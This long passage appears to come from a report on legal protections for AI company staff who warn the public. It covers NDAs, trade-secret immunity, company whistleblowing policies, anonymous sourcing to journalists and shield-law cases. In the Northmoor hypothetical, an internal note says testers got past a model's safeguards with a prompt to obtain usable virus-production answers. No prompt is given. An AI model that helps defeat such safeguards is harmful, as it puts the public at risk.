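The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) is the best recent official account of how NDAs affect employees. GAO, which investigates matters for Congress, interviewed officials from the SEC, the federal tax and workplace-safety agencies, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition. It also interviewed specialists from six organisations that help whistleblowers or advise employers.

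Most of the specialists said that unclear or overly restrictive NDAs discourage people from reporting. They explained that a court would probably refuse to enforce a very broad NDA against someone who reported wrongdoing, but the people who signed it might not know this. Specialists from two organisations added that the cost of a lawyer could put people off. This adds to the problem because an employee may need a lawyer to find out that the NDA has no force.

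The FTC and the Labor Department have said publicly that contracts cannot stop people from reporting to them. OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, also will not approve a settlement of a retaliation complaint that would stop the employee from talking to the government. But of the four agencies, only the SEC reported taking direct action against companies over restrictive NDAs.

GAO chose the agencies and organisations for their experience and did not survey employees, so its report cannot be used to estimate how many people stayed silent because of an NDA. The explanation is still convincing, because it requires only that employees believe what they have signed. It applies even more strongly to the press, because an NDA often does forbid talking to a journalist. GAO was studying reports to government, and employees who fear that an NDA forbids those are usually mistaken about the law.

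### What AI companies promise their staff

Several AI companies now publish policies on raising concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, even if it later proves unfounded. A later version has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns, and a section on external reporting. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* presents OpenAI's updated policy as going further than Anthropic's.

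Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for staff: an alert system for incidents that may involve harmful use, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety framework. Anthropic's whistleblowing policy describes internal reports of such breaches as legally protected, and AIWI wanted to know which law the company meant. One answer is now California's § 1102.5, since a large developer that breaches its published framework violates SB 53.

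Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, according to Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Google's general code of conduct includes a promise not to retaliate and covers both employees and contractors. When AIWI commented on Anthropic's policy, four of the six major AI companies it follows had not published theirs.

Company whistleblowing policies can cover more subjects than the law does. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) surveyed companies on whether their policies covered safety concerns that involve no broken rule, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading statements to regulators or evaluators. Four companies said they protected people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty.

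The policies are much more restrictive about who can receive a report. All three of Anthropic's channels are internal. OpenAI's policy also preserves the right to report to government agencies, but the company's 2024 summary of it did not mention the press. A promise not to retaliate against people who use an approved channel does not release them from an NDA if they disclose information elsewhere.

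AIWI advises employees to consider, before reporting a problem internally, how likely it is that senior managers don't know about it. A report may be enough to fix a problem managers don't know about, but if they know and have decided to go ahead, it may do little except reveal who objects.

### Trade-secret claims

A company can bring a trade-secret claim even against someone who never signed an NDA. It can sue under state law or under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, whose text WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, reproduces with the rest of the federal trade-secret chapter. For a federal claim, the company must establish three things:

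1. The information is a trade secret. The company took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has actual or potential economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
2. The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. This is easy for an AI company to show.
3. The employee misappropriated the secret, for example by disclosing it without consent despite a duty to keep it confidential.

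The economic-value test excludes a lot of information that companies would prefer to hide. A company may want to hide a failed safety test because it would alarm customers, but that doesn't mean the result gives the company an advantage over competitors who don't know about it. In 2025 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled that an employer's passwords were not trade secrets, according to WilmerHale, even though every company keeps its passwords confidential. But a California court held the same year that a company's membership list was a trade secret, so the category can include fairly ordinary business records.

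Employees can also get into trouble before they disclose anything. WilmerHale describes a 2025 case in which employees had downloaded files, but the company, Columbia, could not show that they had used or disclosed any secrets. The court held that acquiring a secret by breaking a duty of secrecy could be enough, but did not decide whether the employees had done so by downloading the files. An AI researcher who copies test reports to a personal account in case they are needed later is taking a legal risk, even if no journalist sees them.

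A court can order an employee who is found liable to pay the company's actual losses and legal fees, plus up to twice the losses if the employee acted wilfully and maliciously. If the losses were $10 million, the total could reach $30 million before fees. Losses can be much higher in claims between companies. Propel Fuels won $605 million from the oil company Phillips 66, and the judge added $200 million. The jury in that case had to decide separately on each of 88 alleged secrets, but a short, carefully worded warning would give a company far fewer secrets to allege.

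Criminal prosecution is less likely. To convict someone of stealing trade secrets, which carries up to ten years in prison, prosecutors must prove that the person intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. An engineer who wants to warn the public usually doesn't intend to benefit anyone economically. A separate offence, which carries up to 15 years, applies to people who intend or know that taking or passing on a secret will benefit a foreign government. Someone who posted a leading model's weights online might face this charge, because prosecutors could argue that they knew foreign governments would download them.

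### The immunity for confidential reports

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives some whistleblowers immunity from civil and criminal liability under any federal or state trade-secret law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). The immunity was meant to ensure that employers "cannot bully whistleblowers" by threatening to sue them for trade-secret theft (quoted in Troutman 2019). It covers contractors and consultants as well as employees.

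Outside of court filings, the disclosure must meet every requirement in the table.

| Requirement | Telling the state attorney general that the company broke the law | Telling the attorney general about a danger that breaks no law | Telling a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee makes the disclosure in confidence | Yes | Yes | No, if the newspaper may publish it |
| It goes, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local official, or to an attorney | Yes | Yes | No |
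| Its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

The disclosure must also be made in confidence, and telling a newspaper for publication does not meet that requirement, even though an employee might argue that it "indirectly" informs officials who read the paper. The word "indirectly" more naturally covers someone who passes a document to an official through a trusted intermediary.

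The list of recipients also leaves out some organizations that AI staff might reasonably want to tell. The immunity would not cover an engineer in California who sent a secret training method to the European Commission's AI Office, which is not a federal, state or local authority, or to an independent evaluator such as METR. If the company had invited the evaluator in, however, the engineer could argue that the company had consented to the disclosure, which would mean there was no misappropriation.

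The word "solely" can cause problems for people with mixed motives. In Unum Group v. Loftus (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He said he had done this to report wrongdoing. The federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because it could not yet tell what the documents contained or whether he planned to use them for anything else. An employee who eventually wins because of the immunity may therefore still have to pay to defend the case.

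The federal immunity in section 1833(b) covers only reports of suspected violations of law, which is its most serious gap for AI. Suppose a safety researcher finds that a model gives effective help with biological weapons, and the company's plan to release it breaks no law. SB 53 protects the researcher from retaliation for telling the state attorney general. But if the report includes a secret testing method, the federal immunity probably does not apply. The researcher could argue that a lawsuit over the report would itself be illegal retaliation under SB 53, but it is uncertain whether a state law could defeat a federal trade-secret claim. Congress could close the gap by adding a few words to section 1833(b) to cover reports of substantial and specific dangers.

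In practice, the word "suspected" may help employees, because they do not have to be right that the company broke the law. SB 53 has also added to the legal requirements that the largest companies can violate. A researcher who suspects that a release violates the company's published safety framework can report it, and the report should state that suspicion.

The immunity also does not excuse hacking or other unlawful access, according to the official text in govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It applies only to trade-secret law, so an employee whom the company sues for breaking an NDA would still need the public-policy defence, which is fairly strong for a confidential report to an official.

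Any contract between an employer and an employee about trade secrets or confidential information must either mention the immunity or refer to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer that does neither cannot collect the extra damages or its legal fees from that employee. In the earlier example, the most the company could win would fall from $30 million to $10 million.

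### Which AI information is a trade secret

Courts decide these questions case by case, and few have yet considered information from inside an AI company. The table gives the likely answer for five common kinds of such information.

| Information | Would it help a competitor? | Is it likely to be a trade secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, because a competitor could run the model without paying to train it | Almost certainly, unless the company has published them |
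| Training methods | Yes, because they save costly experiments, including failed ones | Usually |
| Evaluation results | Sometimes, if they reveal how a system works or how far ahead it is | Detailed scores and test questions often are, but a general finding that a model is dangerous may well not be |
| Safety incidents | Sometimes, if the details reveal how the company's systems are built | The fact that an incident happened usually is not, but a technical report on it may be |
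| Management decisions | Occasionally, if they reveal future products or launch dates | A decision to ignore a warning or skip a promised test usually is not |

The public rarely needs the information that competitors want most. For example, people can understand that a company ignored a failed test without seeing the model's weights. This should make it easier to protect public warnings without letting companies obtain secrets by hiring each other's staff.

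Evaluation results are the hardest kind of information to classify. A company could argue that even a general finding has value to competitors, who might quote it to customers or learn from it that a certain approach to safety doesn't work. The argument about customers seems weak, because the competitor would profit from the company's bad publicity rather than from useful knowledge. The argument about safety approaches is stronger if the finding identifies the approach, but much weaker if it reveals only that the safeguards failed.

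An employee who checks only for trade secrets could still publish dangerous information, such as an unpatched weakness in the company's security. A broad NDA probably covers everything in the table, whether or not it is a trade secret.

### Rewriting an internal finding as a public warning

Imagine that a company called Northmoor has announced a new model, Kestrel 3, and has published a safety framework. An engineer on its testing team reads this internal note:

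> Kestrel 3 gave usable answers to 148 of our 200 questions on producing a dangerous virus. Kestrel 2 did so for 22. Testers got past the safeguards with the prompt in Appendix B. The score rose after we switched to training on purchased laboratory records. Our framework requires a delay if the score is above 50%. The product team has decided to keep the 14 May launch date.

The engineer could give the public this version:

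> Northmoor plans to release Kestrel 3 even though its own tests found that the model can effectively help someone produce a dangerous virus. The model is much more capable of this than the company's current one, and its safeguards did not prevent it from helping. Northmoor's published framework requires a delay in these circumstances. Managers know about the result and have decided to go ahead.

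The engineer has removed the prompt because it could help someone cause harm, and the training data because competitors could copy the idea. The exact scores, the number of questions and the launch date might also be valuable to competitors. The account still describes the danger, the broken promise and the managers' decision.

The warning is less convincing without the numbers. The model scored 74%, well above the 50% limit, but readers cannot tell whether it exceeded the limit by a little or a lot. Biologists cannot judge whether the questions were difficult or whether the answers would have worked. Northmoor could call the test preliminary or say it has since improved the safeguards, and the engineer could not rebut this without revealing more. Showing the note to a journalist who promises not to publish it would help the journalist verify the story, but it would still be a disclosure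 under both the NDA and trade-secret law.

The engineer can recover some of this credibility. Anyone can read the published framework and ask Northmoor whether Kestrel 3 exceeded the limit. If SB 53 covers Northmoor as a large developer, a false denial would be risky, because the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The engineer could also send the full note to the attorney general in confidence, as evidence that Northmoor is about to break its framework, and tell the public that officials have it. The immunity should cover that report, although Northmoor might argue that the engineer's real purpose was publicity.

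The rewritten warning would give Northmoor little basis for a trade-secret claim, but it would still reveal a confidential test result and a confidential decision. Northmoor could therefore sue for breach of the NDA, and under the reasoning in Callington, the report to the attorney general would not excuse the statement to the press.

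## Anonymous reporting to journalists and how sources are protected

Anonymity is often the best protection for employees who talk to the press, because US law gives them so little and a company cannot dismiss or sue someone it cannot identify. Staying anonymous depends on how careful the source and the journalist are and, if the company goes to court, on whether a judge can force the journalist to name the source. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Whistleblowing to the Media* warns that even an anonymous disclosure to the press carries more risk of identification than a tip to the government. Officials who run whistleblower programmes must by law keep a tipster's identity confidential, but a journalist's promise to do so has no such legal guarantee.

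### Agreeing the terms

Suppose the Northmoor engineer, who knows that Kestrel 3 failed its safety test, contacts a reporter. They first need to agree on how the reporter may use what the engineer says. Under *Best Practices*, guidance from New York University's Ethics and Journalism Initiative, a conversation is on the record by default once the reporter has identified themselves. If the engineer describes the test before asking for anonymity, they are relying on the reporter's goodwill.

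A journalism textbook from Oxford University Press distinguishes four levels of attribution. The table gives their usual meanings.

| Term | Can the reporter publish the information? | How can the reporter attribute it? |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Yes | By the source's name and title |
| On background | Yes, including direct quotations | By an agreed description, such as "a person who has seen the test results" |
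| On deep background | Yes | To nobody, so the reporter states it in their own voice |
| Off the record | No | Not at all, though some reporters will try to get the same information elsewhere |

Even experienced journalists disagree about what these phrases mean, so the Initiative recommends using plain words instead. The engineer could say, "You may report what the test found and attribute it to a person familiar with Kestrel 3's testing, but you may not quote the note or say which team I work on."

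A promise of anonymity can be legally binding. In Cohen v. Cowles Media (1991), two Minnesota newspapers had promised a campaign adviser anonymity and then named him, and he lost his job the same day. The US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop him from suing them. But most newsrooms require reporters to tell an editor who the source is, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, so a source has reason to ask who else will learn their name. The New York Times adopted such a rule in 2016 (Poynter, 2016).

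### Verifying a source the reporter will not name

Readers cannot check an anonymous source, so the newsroom has to do it for them. At NPR, the US public radio network, only certain senior editors can approve anonymity. *Who said that?* (Ashford-Grooms, 2025) reports that they ask whether the information matters to the public and whether the reporter could get it from anyone else. They also ask whether the source is who they claim to be, is in a position to know, and would suffer real consequences if named.

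To check an anonymous engineer's account of a company test, a reporter could confirm the engineer's job from a staff badge or payslip, then ask detailed questions about how the company ran the test. Someone who had only heard about it from colleagues would soon be unable to answer. The Online News Association's *Confidential sources* advises reporters to look for documents or other people who can confirm an unnamed source's information. Documents need checking too, since anyone with a current AI model can produce a convincing fake internal memo in minutes.

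A second source is most useful when they have independent knowledge. Two people who read the same note can confirm that it exists and what it says, but not that the test was sound. A colleague who ran the test could help assess that, as could an outside biologist who heard a general description of the questions.

The reporter will also ask Northmoor for comment, which is fair to the company and may reveal mistakes, but the request can expose the source. CJR describes how The Intercept, an investigative news site, apparently gave the US government a copy of a leaked classified document when asking for a response. Officials quickly identified the source, who went to prison. The Associated Press email that led to Ankush Khardori's suspension had a similar flaw, because the reporter mentioned having a copy of his memo. A safer email would describe the claims in the reporter's own words and not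 mention any documents.

### Deciding what to withhold

Like the engineer, the reporter would leave out the prompt that got past Kestrel 3's safeguards. Northmoor's trade secrets give the newspaper less reason to hold back than they give the engineer. In Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a public issue, because he played no part in the recording. The Court left open whether this reasoning extends to trade secrets. Still, the newspaper never signed a confidentiality agreement, so the company will usually find it easier to sue the source.

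The hardest choice is how to describe the source. The Associated Press (AP) accepts anonymous information only from a credible source with direct knowledge. News Literacy Matters (2019) explains that the AP stylebook tells reporters to establish that credibility in the story and, where relevant, give the source's motive. Reporters usually agree on the description with the source before publication.

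Each detail about a source that reassures readers also helps the company identify that source. "A senior member of Northmoor's biological-risk team who attended the launch meeting" is much more persuasive than "a person familiar with the testing", but it might describe only two people. In 2019 the New York Times profiled the official whose complaint led to President Trump's first impeachment. The profile did not name him, but CJR observes that almost anyone who had worked with him could have recognised him.

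### How companies identify sources

Most leak investigations start with records the employer already has. A company's systems can show who opened a file, when, and whether they printed, copied or forwarded it. In The Intercept's case, investigators found that six people had printed the document. One of them, Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the outlet from her work computer.

Documents can also identify the person who leaked them, for example through employee-specific codes like those Meta allegedly used. A company can mark each person's copy invisibly by slightly changing its spacing or wording. Many colour printers add tiny yellow dots that encode the date and the printer's serial number. Files carry metadata, such as the name of the last person to edit them. Photographing the screen avoids the file's metadata but may still capture a watermark.

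Even an article that reproduces no leaked document shows the company what the source knew. Suppose 400 people at an AI company opened a note about a test, 30 attended a meeting about the launch, and 6 did both. If the article reports the test result and a remark from the meeting, the company can narrow the suspects to those 6 if it assumes the reporter had one source. If the reporter had more than one, any of the 424 people who opened the note or attended the meeting could be a source.

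| What the article contains | Who could have provided it | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| The test result only | Anyone who opened the note | 400 |
| The remark only | Anyone at the meeting | 30 |
| Both, from one source | Anyone who opened the note and attended the meeting | 6 |
| Both, possibly from two sources | Anyone who did either | 424 |

The last figure is 400 plus 30, minus the 6 people who are in both groups. A second source therefore protects the first as well as making the story more reliable. This works only if the company knows there might be two sources, so the reporter could write "according to two people familiar with the matter". If the company wrongly assumes there was only one, it may punish one of the 6 even though that person told the reporter nothing.

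Paraphrasing also makes the source harder to identify. If the article quotes a manager's exact words, the source was probably in the room or has seen a transcript. If it says only that managers knew about the result and went ahead, one of the 30 could have told a colleague, who told the reporter. Quoting the note is risky too. If 40 people opened an early draft and the quoted sentence appears only in that draft, the number of suspects falls from 400 to 40.

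Suspicion can also fall on people because of what they are known to care about. For example, the suspected leak from OpenAI to The Information concerned the monitoring of AI models, which Balesni had been working on. He denied being the source.

### Protective practice

Press-freedom groups and newsrooms give sources broadly similar advice, beginning with not using work equipment to contact journalists. A company can monitor its own laptops, phones and networks, and encryption does not protect a message if software on the laptop is recording the screen.

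For conversations, newsrooms usually recommend Signal, a free app that encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. Signal also keeps very few records. When prosecutors subpoenaed it in 2016, it could provide only the times when a user had created an account and last connected. Users can set messages to disappear after a chosen time, but the recipient can still photograph them.

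Many large newsrooms also run SecureDrop, a system for receiving documents. It works as follows:

1. The source opens the newsroom's SecureDrop page using the Tor browser, which hides their location by sending the connection through several computers.
2. The system gives the source a random codename instead of asking for a name or email address.
3. The source uploads a message or files, which the system encrypts.
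4. A journalist opens them on a computer that never connects to the internet.
5. The source returns later with the codename to read any reply.

SecureDrop does not remove a company's hidden markings from a document. Using Tor at the office could also attract attention, even if the company could not see what the employee was doing. Some sources are safest describing a document without copying it, which also reduces their legal risk but gives the reporter less evidence.

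Journalists protect sources by keeping fewer records. A reporter who never writes down an engineer's name has no note for a court to demand, and meeting the engineer in person leaves no call record. But newsrooms need to delete records routinely, because destroying them after a subpoena arrives can be a crime. They also need to keep enough notes to defend the story if the company sues for libel.

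Encryption and sparse notes matter more if investigators seize a reporter's devices. In early 2026, federal agents searched the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson. The Freedom of the Press Foundation says the warrant application did not mention the Privacy Protection Act, the federal law meant to prevent most such searches. In March, Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026) announced a bill to strengthen that law, partly by limiting the use of improperly obtained evidence.

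### Branzburg v. Hayes and the missing federal shield law

If a company cannot identify a source from its own records, it may ask a court to make the journalist testify. Journalists can sometimes refuse under the reporter's privilege created by judges or a shield law passed by a legislature.

The Supreme Court has considered in detail only once whether the First Amendment lets journalists refuse to testify about their reporting. In Branzburg v. Hayes (1972), three journalists had refused to tell grand juries, which decide whether to bring criminal charges, what they had learned while reporting on drug-making and the Black Panthers. The Court ruled 5–4 against them. But Justice Powell, who cast the deciding vote, wrote separately that courts should weigh press freedom against the need for testimony in each case. Most federal appeals courts later relied on his opinion to recognise a qualified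 privilege, especially in civil cases. This privilege lets journalists refuse to testify unless the need for their evidence is strong enough.

Almost every state and the District of Columbia has a shield law or recognises a reporter's privilege, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Congress has never passed a federal shield law. The main proposal, the PRESS Act, would generally stop federal agencies and courts from forcing journalists or their technology providers to identify sources. MediaPost's *PRESS Act to Protect Journalists And Sources Reintroduced In Congress* (2023) describes a version with exceptions for terrorism, imminent violence and offences against children. Officials might try to use the terrorism or imminent violence exception against a reporter whose source had warned about an AI-designed weapon, but the article's subject alone would not justify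 it.

The House passed a nearly identical bill unanimously in 2022, but Senator Tom Cotton blocked it (Roll Call, 2023). Freedom of the Press Foundation's *New Congress must prioritize press freedom* says the bill came close to passing in 2024, until Trump told Republicans to kill it. The Foundation, a non-profit that maintains SecureDrop, wants the Congress that meets in January 2027 to try again, though Trump could still veto the bill.

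### O'Grady and California's shield law

California's shield law is among the strongest and is part of the state constitution. Contempt is the usual penalty for defying a court order, but a judge cannot hold a journalist in contempt for refusing to reveal a source or unpublished information. In a civil case, this protection is absolute if nobody is suing the journalist. A judge may impose other penalties on a journalist who is a defendant, such as treating a disputed fact as proved.

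The leading case on leaks from technology companies is O'Grady v. Superior Court (2006). In November 2004 two websites, including one run by Jason O'Grady, published details of an unreleased Apple device for connecting musical instruments to a computer. Apple sued the unknown people who had leaked the plans and demanded records from the company that handled O'Grady's email. A trial judge allowed this, but a California appeals court reversed the decision for three reasons:

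1. A federal law, the Stored Communications Act, forbade the email company to hand over the contents of messages in response to a civil subpoena.
2. The shield law covered the websites. Their operators gathered and selected news much as a magazine does, and the court refused to judge whether the story was important enough to count as journalism.
3. The constitutional privilege also protected the source. Apple had not done enough to find the source by other means, such as questioning its own employees under oath.

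O'Grady should help an AI employee who gives information to a newspaper or an independent newsletter in California. It may help less if the employee posts anonymously on a site like LessWrong, because the court contrasted the websites in the case with open forums where anyone can post. The Stored Communications Act protects the contents of messages much better than records of who contacted whom, and it does not stop a company from reading messages on its own systems.

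A company may be able to avoid the shield law by suing in federal court under the federal trade-secret statute. The judge would then apply federal privilege law, which protects sources less. Neither law excuses employees from testifying, so the six suspects could not rely on either one to refuse if Northmoor's lawyers asked each of them under oath whether they had spoken to the reporter.

### The Catherine Herridge case

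The most important current case about sources concerns the FBI rather than a company. In 2017 Catherine Herridge of Fox News reported on an investigation of Yanping Chen, a Chinese-born scientist who had founded a college in Virginia. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Chen. Fox published photographs that agents had taken from her home and an FBI record of an interview with her daughter. Chen sued the FBI and other agencies under the Privacy Act, which forbids the government to disclose certain personal records. She subpoenaed Herridge to find out who had leaked the material.

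Judge Christopher Cooper rejected Chen's demand for documents but ordered Herridge to testify. He acknowledged the "critical role that confidential sources play" in investigative journalism, Fortune (2023) reported, but found that Chen's need for the evidence outweighed it. *Chen v. FBI* (2024), by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, explains that Herridge had to disobey the order and be held in contempt before she could appeal. She refused to name her source, and in February 2024 Cooper fined her $800 a day but suspended the fine during her appeal.

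In September 2025 the D.C. Circuit ruled against her. Katsas (2025), in *Yanping Chen v. FBI*, applied a test with two parts:

- **Centrality.** The source's identity must be crucial to the case. Chen could hardly prove that officials had broken the law intentionally without knowing who they were.
- **Exhaustion.** The person seeking the name must have tried every reasonable alternative. Chen had questioned 18 current and former government employees under oath, obtained written declarations from 22 and issued more than a dozen other subpoenas.

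Herridge did not dispute either point on appeal. She argued that the court should also weigh the public value of her reporting against Chen's private interest, since Chen might recover as little as $1,000. The court held that an earlier decision, Lee v. Department of Justice (2005), had upheld orders to testify without that balancing. It also refused to create a broader privilege under judge-made law, noting that state rules vary widely.

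The ruling is hard on sources, but Chen has a serious argument. The Privacy Act is of little use if the government can leak private material about someone it has decided not to charge and nobody can find out who did it. Balancing would protect more sources, but it would make a reporter's promise of confidentiality depend on what a judge later thought of the story. The Freedom of the Press Foundation objects that the two-part test treats the public interest as secondary, and that the court sealed records relevant to whether the leak or a later Defense Department decision had harmed Chen.

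The dispute over the fine moved quickly in 2026, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former Fox News reporter held in contempt*:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 May | The D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case |
| 23 June | It refused to keep the fine on hold while she went to the Supreme Court |
| 26 June | Chief Justice Roberts paused the fine temporarily |
| 2 July | The Supreme Court declined to extend the pause, though Justice Kavanaugh would have done so |
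| 7 August | Judge Cooper said the fine was still suspended and ordered the court to return what she had paid |

*Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* (Stern, 2026) reports that the refund came to $14,400, or 18 days of fines. A full year of fines would total $292,000. In July Chen had asked Cooper to raise the fine and to forbid anyone to help Herridge pay it. A judge in an earlier Privacy Act case had imposed such a ban, barring others from helping the reporter Toni Locy with her fines, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

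The Desk's *Judge pauses fines against ex-Fox reporter Catherine Herridge during review* (2026) reports that Herridge's fine will stay on hold until the Supreme Court declines the case or decides it. On 2 December, City Journal's *Catherine Herridge and What’s at Stake for Investigative Journalism* said the Court was expected to decide that week whether to hear it. Judith Miller, who wrote the article, spent 85 days in jail for refusing to identify a source when she worked for the New York Times. Stern, who campaigns for press freedom, warns that Herridge could also face prison if she loses and still refuses to testify.

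An AI company could use the same test to look for a leaker. If Northmoor sued an unknown employee in a federal court in Washington, the source's name would be central to the case, because the company could not win damages without a defendant. The reporter's main protection would then be the requirement that Northmoor first exhaust other ways of finding the name. Northmoor could question six suspects under oath in a week or two, but questioning 424 would take far longer, and a judge might not accept that it had exhausted the alternatives until it had questioned many of them. An article that leaves many suspects therefore protects the source better, both legally and practically.

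The D.C. Circuit accepted that a frivolous lawsuit should not defeat the reporter's privilege. A reporter could cite this if a company brought a trade-secret claim over an article that contained no plausible secret. It would help less against a claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement, because these agreements usually cover much more than trade secrets.

### Anonymity and retaliation claims

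A retaliation claim requires proof that the employer knew or suspected who spoke, and anonymity makes that harder to prove. Suppose Northmoor dismisses the engineer in a "restructuring" a month after the article appears. To link the dismissal to the article, the engineer needs evidence that managers suspected them, perhaps an access-log search that covered only six people. The engineer may also have to admit being the source, which would give Northmoor the evidence it needs to sue over the confidentiality agreement or trade secrets.

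California law partly addresses this problem. Section 1102.5 forbids an employer from retaliating because it believes an employee has reported a violation or may report one, even if the employer is wrong. But the suspected report must be to a recipient the statute covers. If Northmoor dismisses a colleague because it wrongly suspects them of reporting a violation to the attorney general, they may have a claim, but § 1102.5 probably does not protect them if the suspected report was to a newspaper.

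An employee could try to combine the two kinds of protection by reporting the danger to a manager by name and speaking to a journalist anonymously. The report to the manager would prove that the company knew of a protected disclosure. It would also make the employee the main suspect when the article appears, and the company could say, as Boeing did, that it dismissed them for the leak. A confidential report to the attorney general through a lawyer would attract less attention and establish what the employee said and when, but it would not show that the company knew about the disclosure.

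Employees therefore need to decide early whether they are relying mainly on secrecy or mainly on the law. Those with a strong statutory claim may be better off reporting under their own name and keeping a careful record of what happens next, while those whose disclosures no statute protects gain little from being easy to identify.

### Organisations that help AI insiders

A lawyer is usually the best person for an employee to talk to first. Attorney–client privilege protects that conversation much more reliably than a reporter's privilege protects a conversation with a journalist. If the employee is reporting a suspected violation of law, federal trade-secret immunity can also cover what they tell the lawyer. The lawyer can then approach an agency or a journalist without naming the client.

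AIWI directs insiders to lawyers who work for free. Its case study, *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, describes how Lawrence Lessig approached Kokotajlo after the Vox article and represented the group without charge. AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets employees anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. For example, an engineer who isn't sure whether a test result is alarming could ask a biologist about results of that kind. This might prevent some false alarms and give other employees the confidence to take their concerns further.

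The Signals Network, a non-profit that works in the US and Europe, supports whistleblowers, including those in the technology industry. It works with news organisations on investigations and can help whistleblowers with legal costs, psychological support and temporary housing. This help matters most after publication, when the reporter may have moved on and the source may have no income. Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit law firm, represented Frances Haugen.

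Employees should find out whether they are talking to a lawyer before they share anything confidential. If a support group's adviser is not a lawyer, telling them about a secret test may breach a confidentiality agreement just as telling a friend would, and a court might be able to make the adviser testify. Support groups are also small compared with the companies whose staff they help, so their promise of support does not guarantee that they will pay for years of litigation.

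### What readers lose

Readers of an anonymous warning can't look up the source's job, past statements or shareholdings. They can't tell whether the source resents a manager or stands to gain from a rival's success. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey cited by the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, 68% of Americans said an anonymous source had at least some influence on whether they found a story credible, including 21% who said it had a great deal of influence.

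How much anonymity hinders readers in judging a claim depends on the claim. If an unnamed engineer says that Northmoor's model exceeded a published safety limit, the engineer's identity matters less once a second source or a document confirms the claim. Officials can also investigate it, and the company can confirm or deny it. But if an unnamed engineer says that AI will probably escape human control within five years, readers mainly need to know how much the engineer understands and how good their past predictions were, and anonymity hides most of that information.

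Newsrooms can reduce the drawbacks of anonymity by limiting what they publish from unnamed sources. The Initiative advises reporters to avoid publishing accusations or insults from unnamed people in most cases, and to explain how a source knows something. A reporter following this advice would leave out the engineer's opinion that Northmoor's managers are reckless, but would report that they kept the launch date after seeing the result.

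A source can also give up anonymity later, as Haugen did. She revealed her name after the Wall Street Journal had reported on the documents, and readers could then judge them alongside her job, her motives and her answers to Facebook's criticisms.

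## Ways to write a protection for public disclosure

Anyone drafting a protection for public disclosure has to decide whom an employee may tell, when, and how much they may reveal.

A researcher works on safety testing at a large AI developer in California. In January she learns that a tester with little hacking experience used the company's next model to take over a simulated business network in eight of ten attempts. The company's already published safety report for the model does not mention the test. She tells her manager on 1 February and the state attorney general's office on 10 February. By 10 June neither has replied, and the release is two weeks away.

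She could tell a reporter about this in three ways:

- **A spoken account.** She says that the model did dangerously well in a cyberattack test and that the safety report omits the result. She gives no figures or documents.
- **The internal report.** She hands over the company's own write-up, with the scores and a description of the test.
- **The report with the method.** She adds the prompts and steps that the model used to break in.

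The company may not have broken any law. SB 53 forbids large developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risks, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law's definition of these risks excludes cyberattacks directed by a person, however large. The company's omission might still be a violation if the test also suggested that the model could carry out such an attack unsupervised. California protects any employee who reasonably suspects a violation, so the researcher would have done best to tell the attorney general that she suspected the safety report was misleading. If she described only the danger, her protection is less certain.

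The official silence is not very surprising because, as LawAI notes, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. If the employee had used the company's anonymous reporting channel instead of telling her manager, the company's silence might have been illegal, since SB 53 would have entitled her to monthly updates on a report within its scope.

The table shows whether each set of rules would protect her from punishment by the company if she went to the reporter on 10 June. The European row assumes that she works in Dublin, and the British row assumes that she works in London. The last row assumes that the company has adopted the 2024 letter's principles.

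| Rules | Spoken account | Internal report | Report with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792, if Congress passed it | No, because reporters are not on the list of recipients | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| SB 53 | No, because reporters are not on the list of recipients | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Probably, if the authority had three months to respond and not six | Only if she reasonably believed that she needed to disclose it to reveal a breach | Probably not, because the method is not needed to reveal the breach |
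| UK Employment Rights Act | Probably, if a tribunal accepts that harm is "likely" | Uncertain, because a tribunal might think she should have shared less | Very unlikely, because it would be hard to call this reasonable |
| 2024 letter | Yes | Probably, unless it contains trade secrets | Probably not, because she would be releasing confidential information unnecessarily |

The two American measures treat all three disclosures alike. Leaving out the attack method would not gain the researcher any protection under them, although it would reduce her exposure to a lawsuit. The European and British rules favor more limited disclosures, but she could not be sure in advance how much of the internal report she could share.

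Her protection would also be uncertain in Dublin and London. In Dublin, she would need to show a breach of EU law, perhaps that the company had failed to deal with a systemic risk under the AI Act. She might also have no protection until the reporter published something. In London, a tribunal would ask what kind of harm she was warning about. An attack on a hospital would count as a danger to people's health, but if she was warning about attacks that empty bank accounts, she might have to argue that the model made crimes likely.

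### Company commitments

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asks AI companies to promise the protection themselves. A promise could protect the researcher sooner than any bill, and there is little risk that employees would abuse it, because the company writes the limits.
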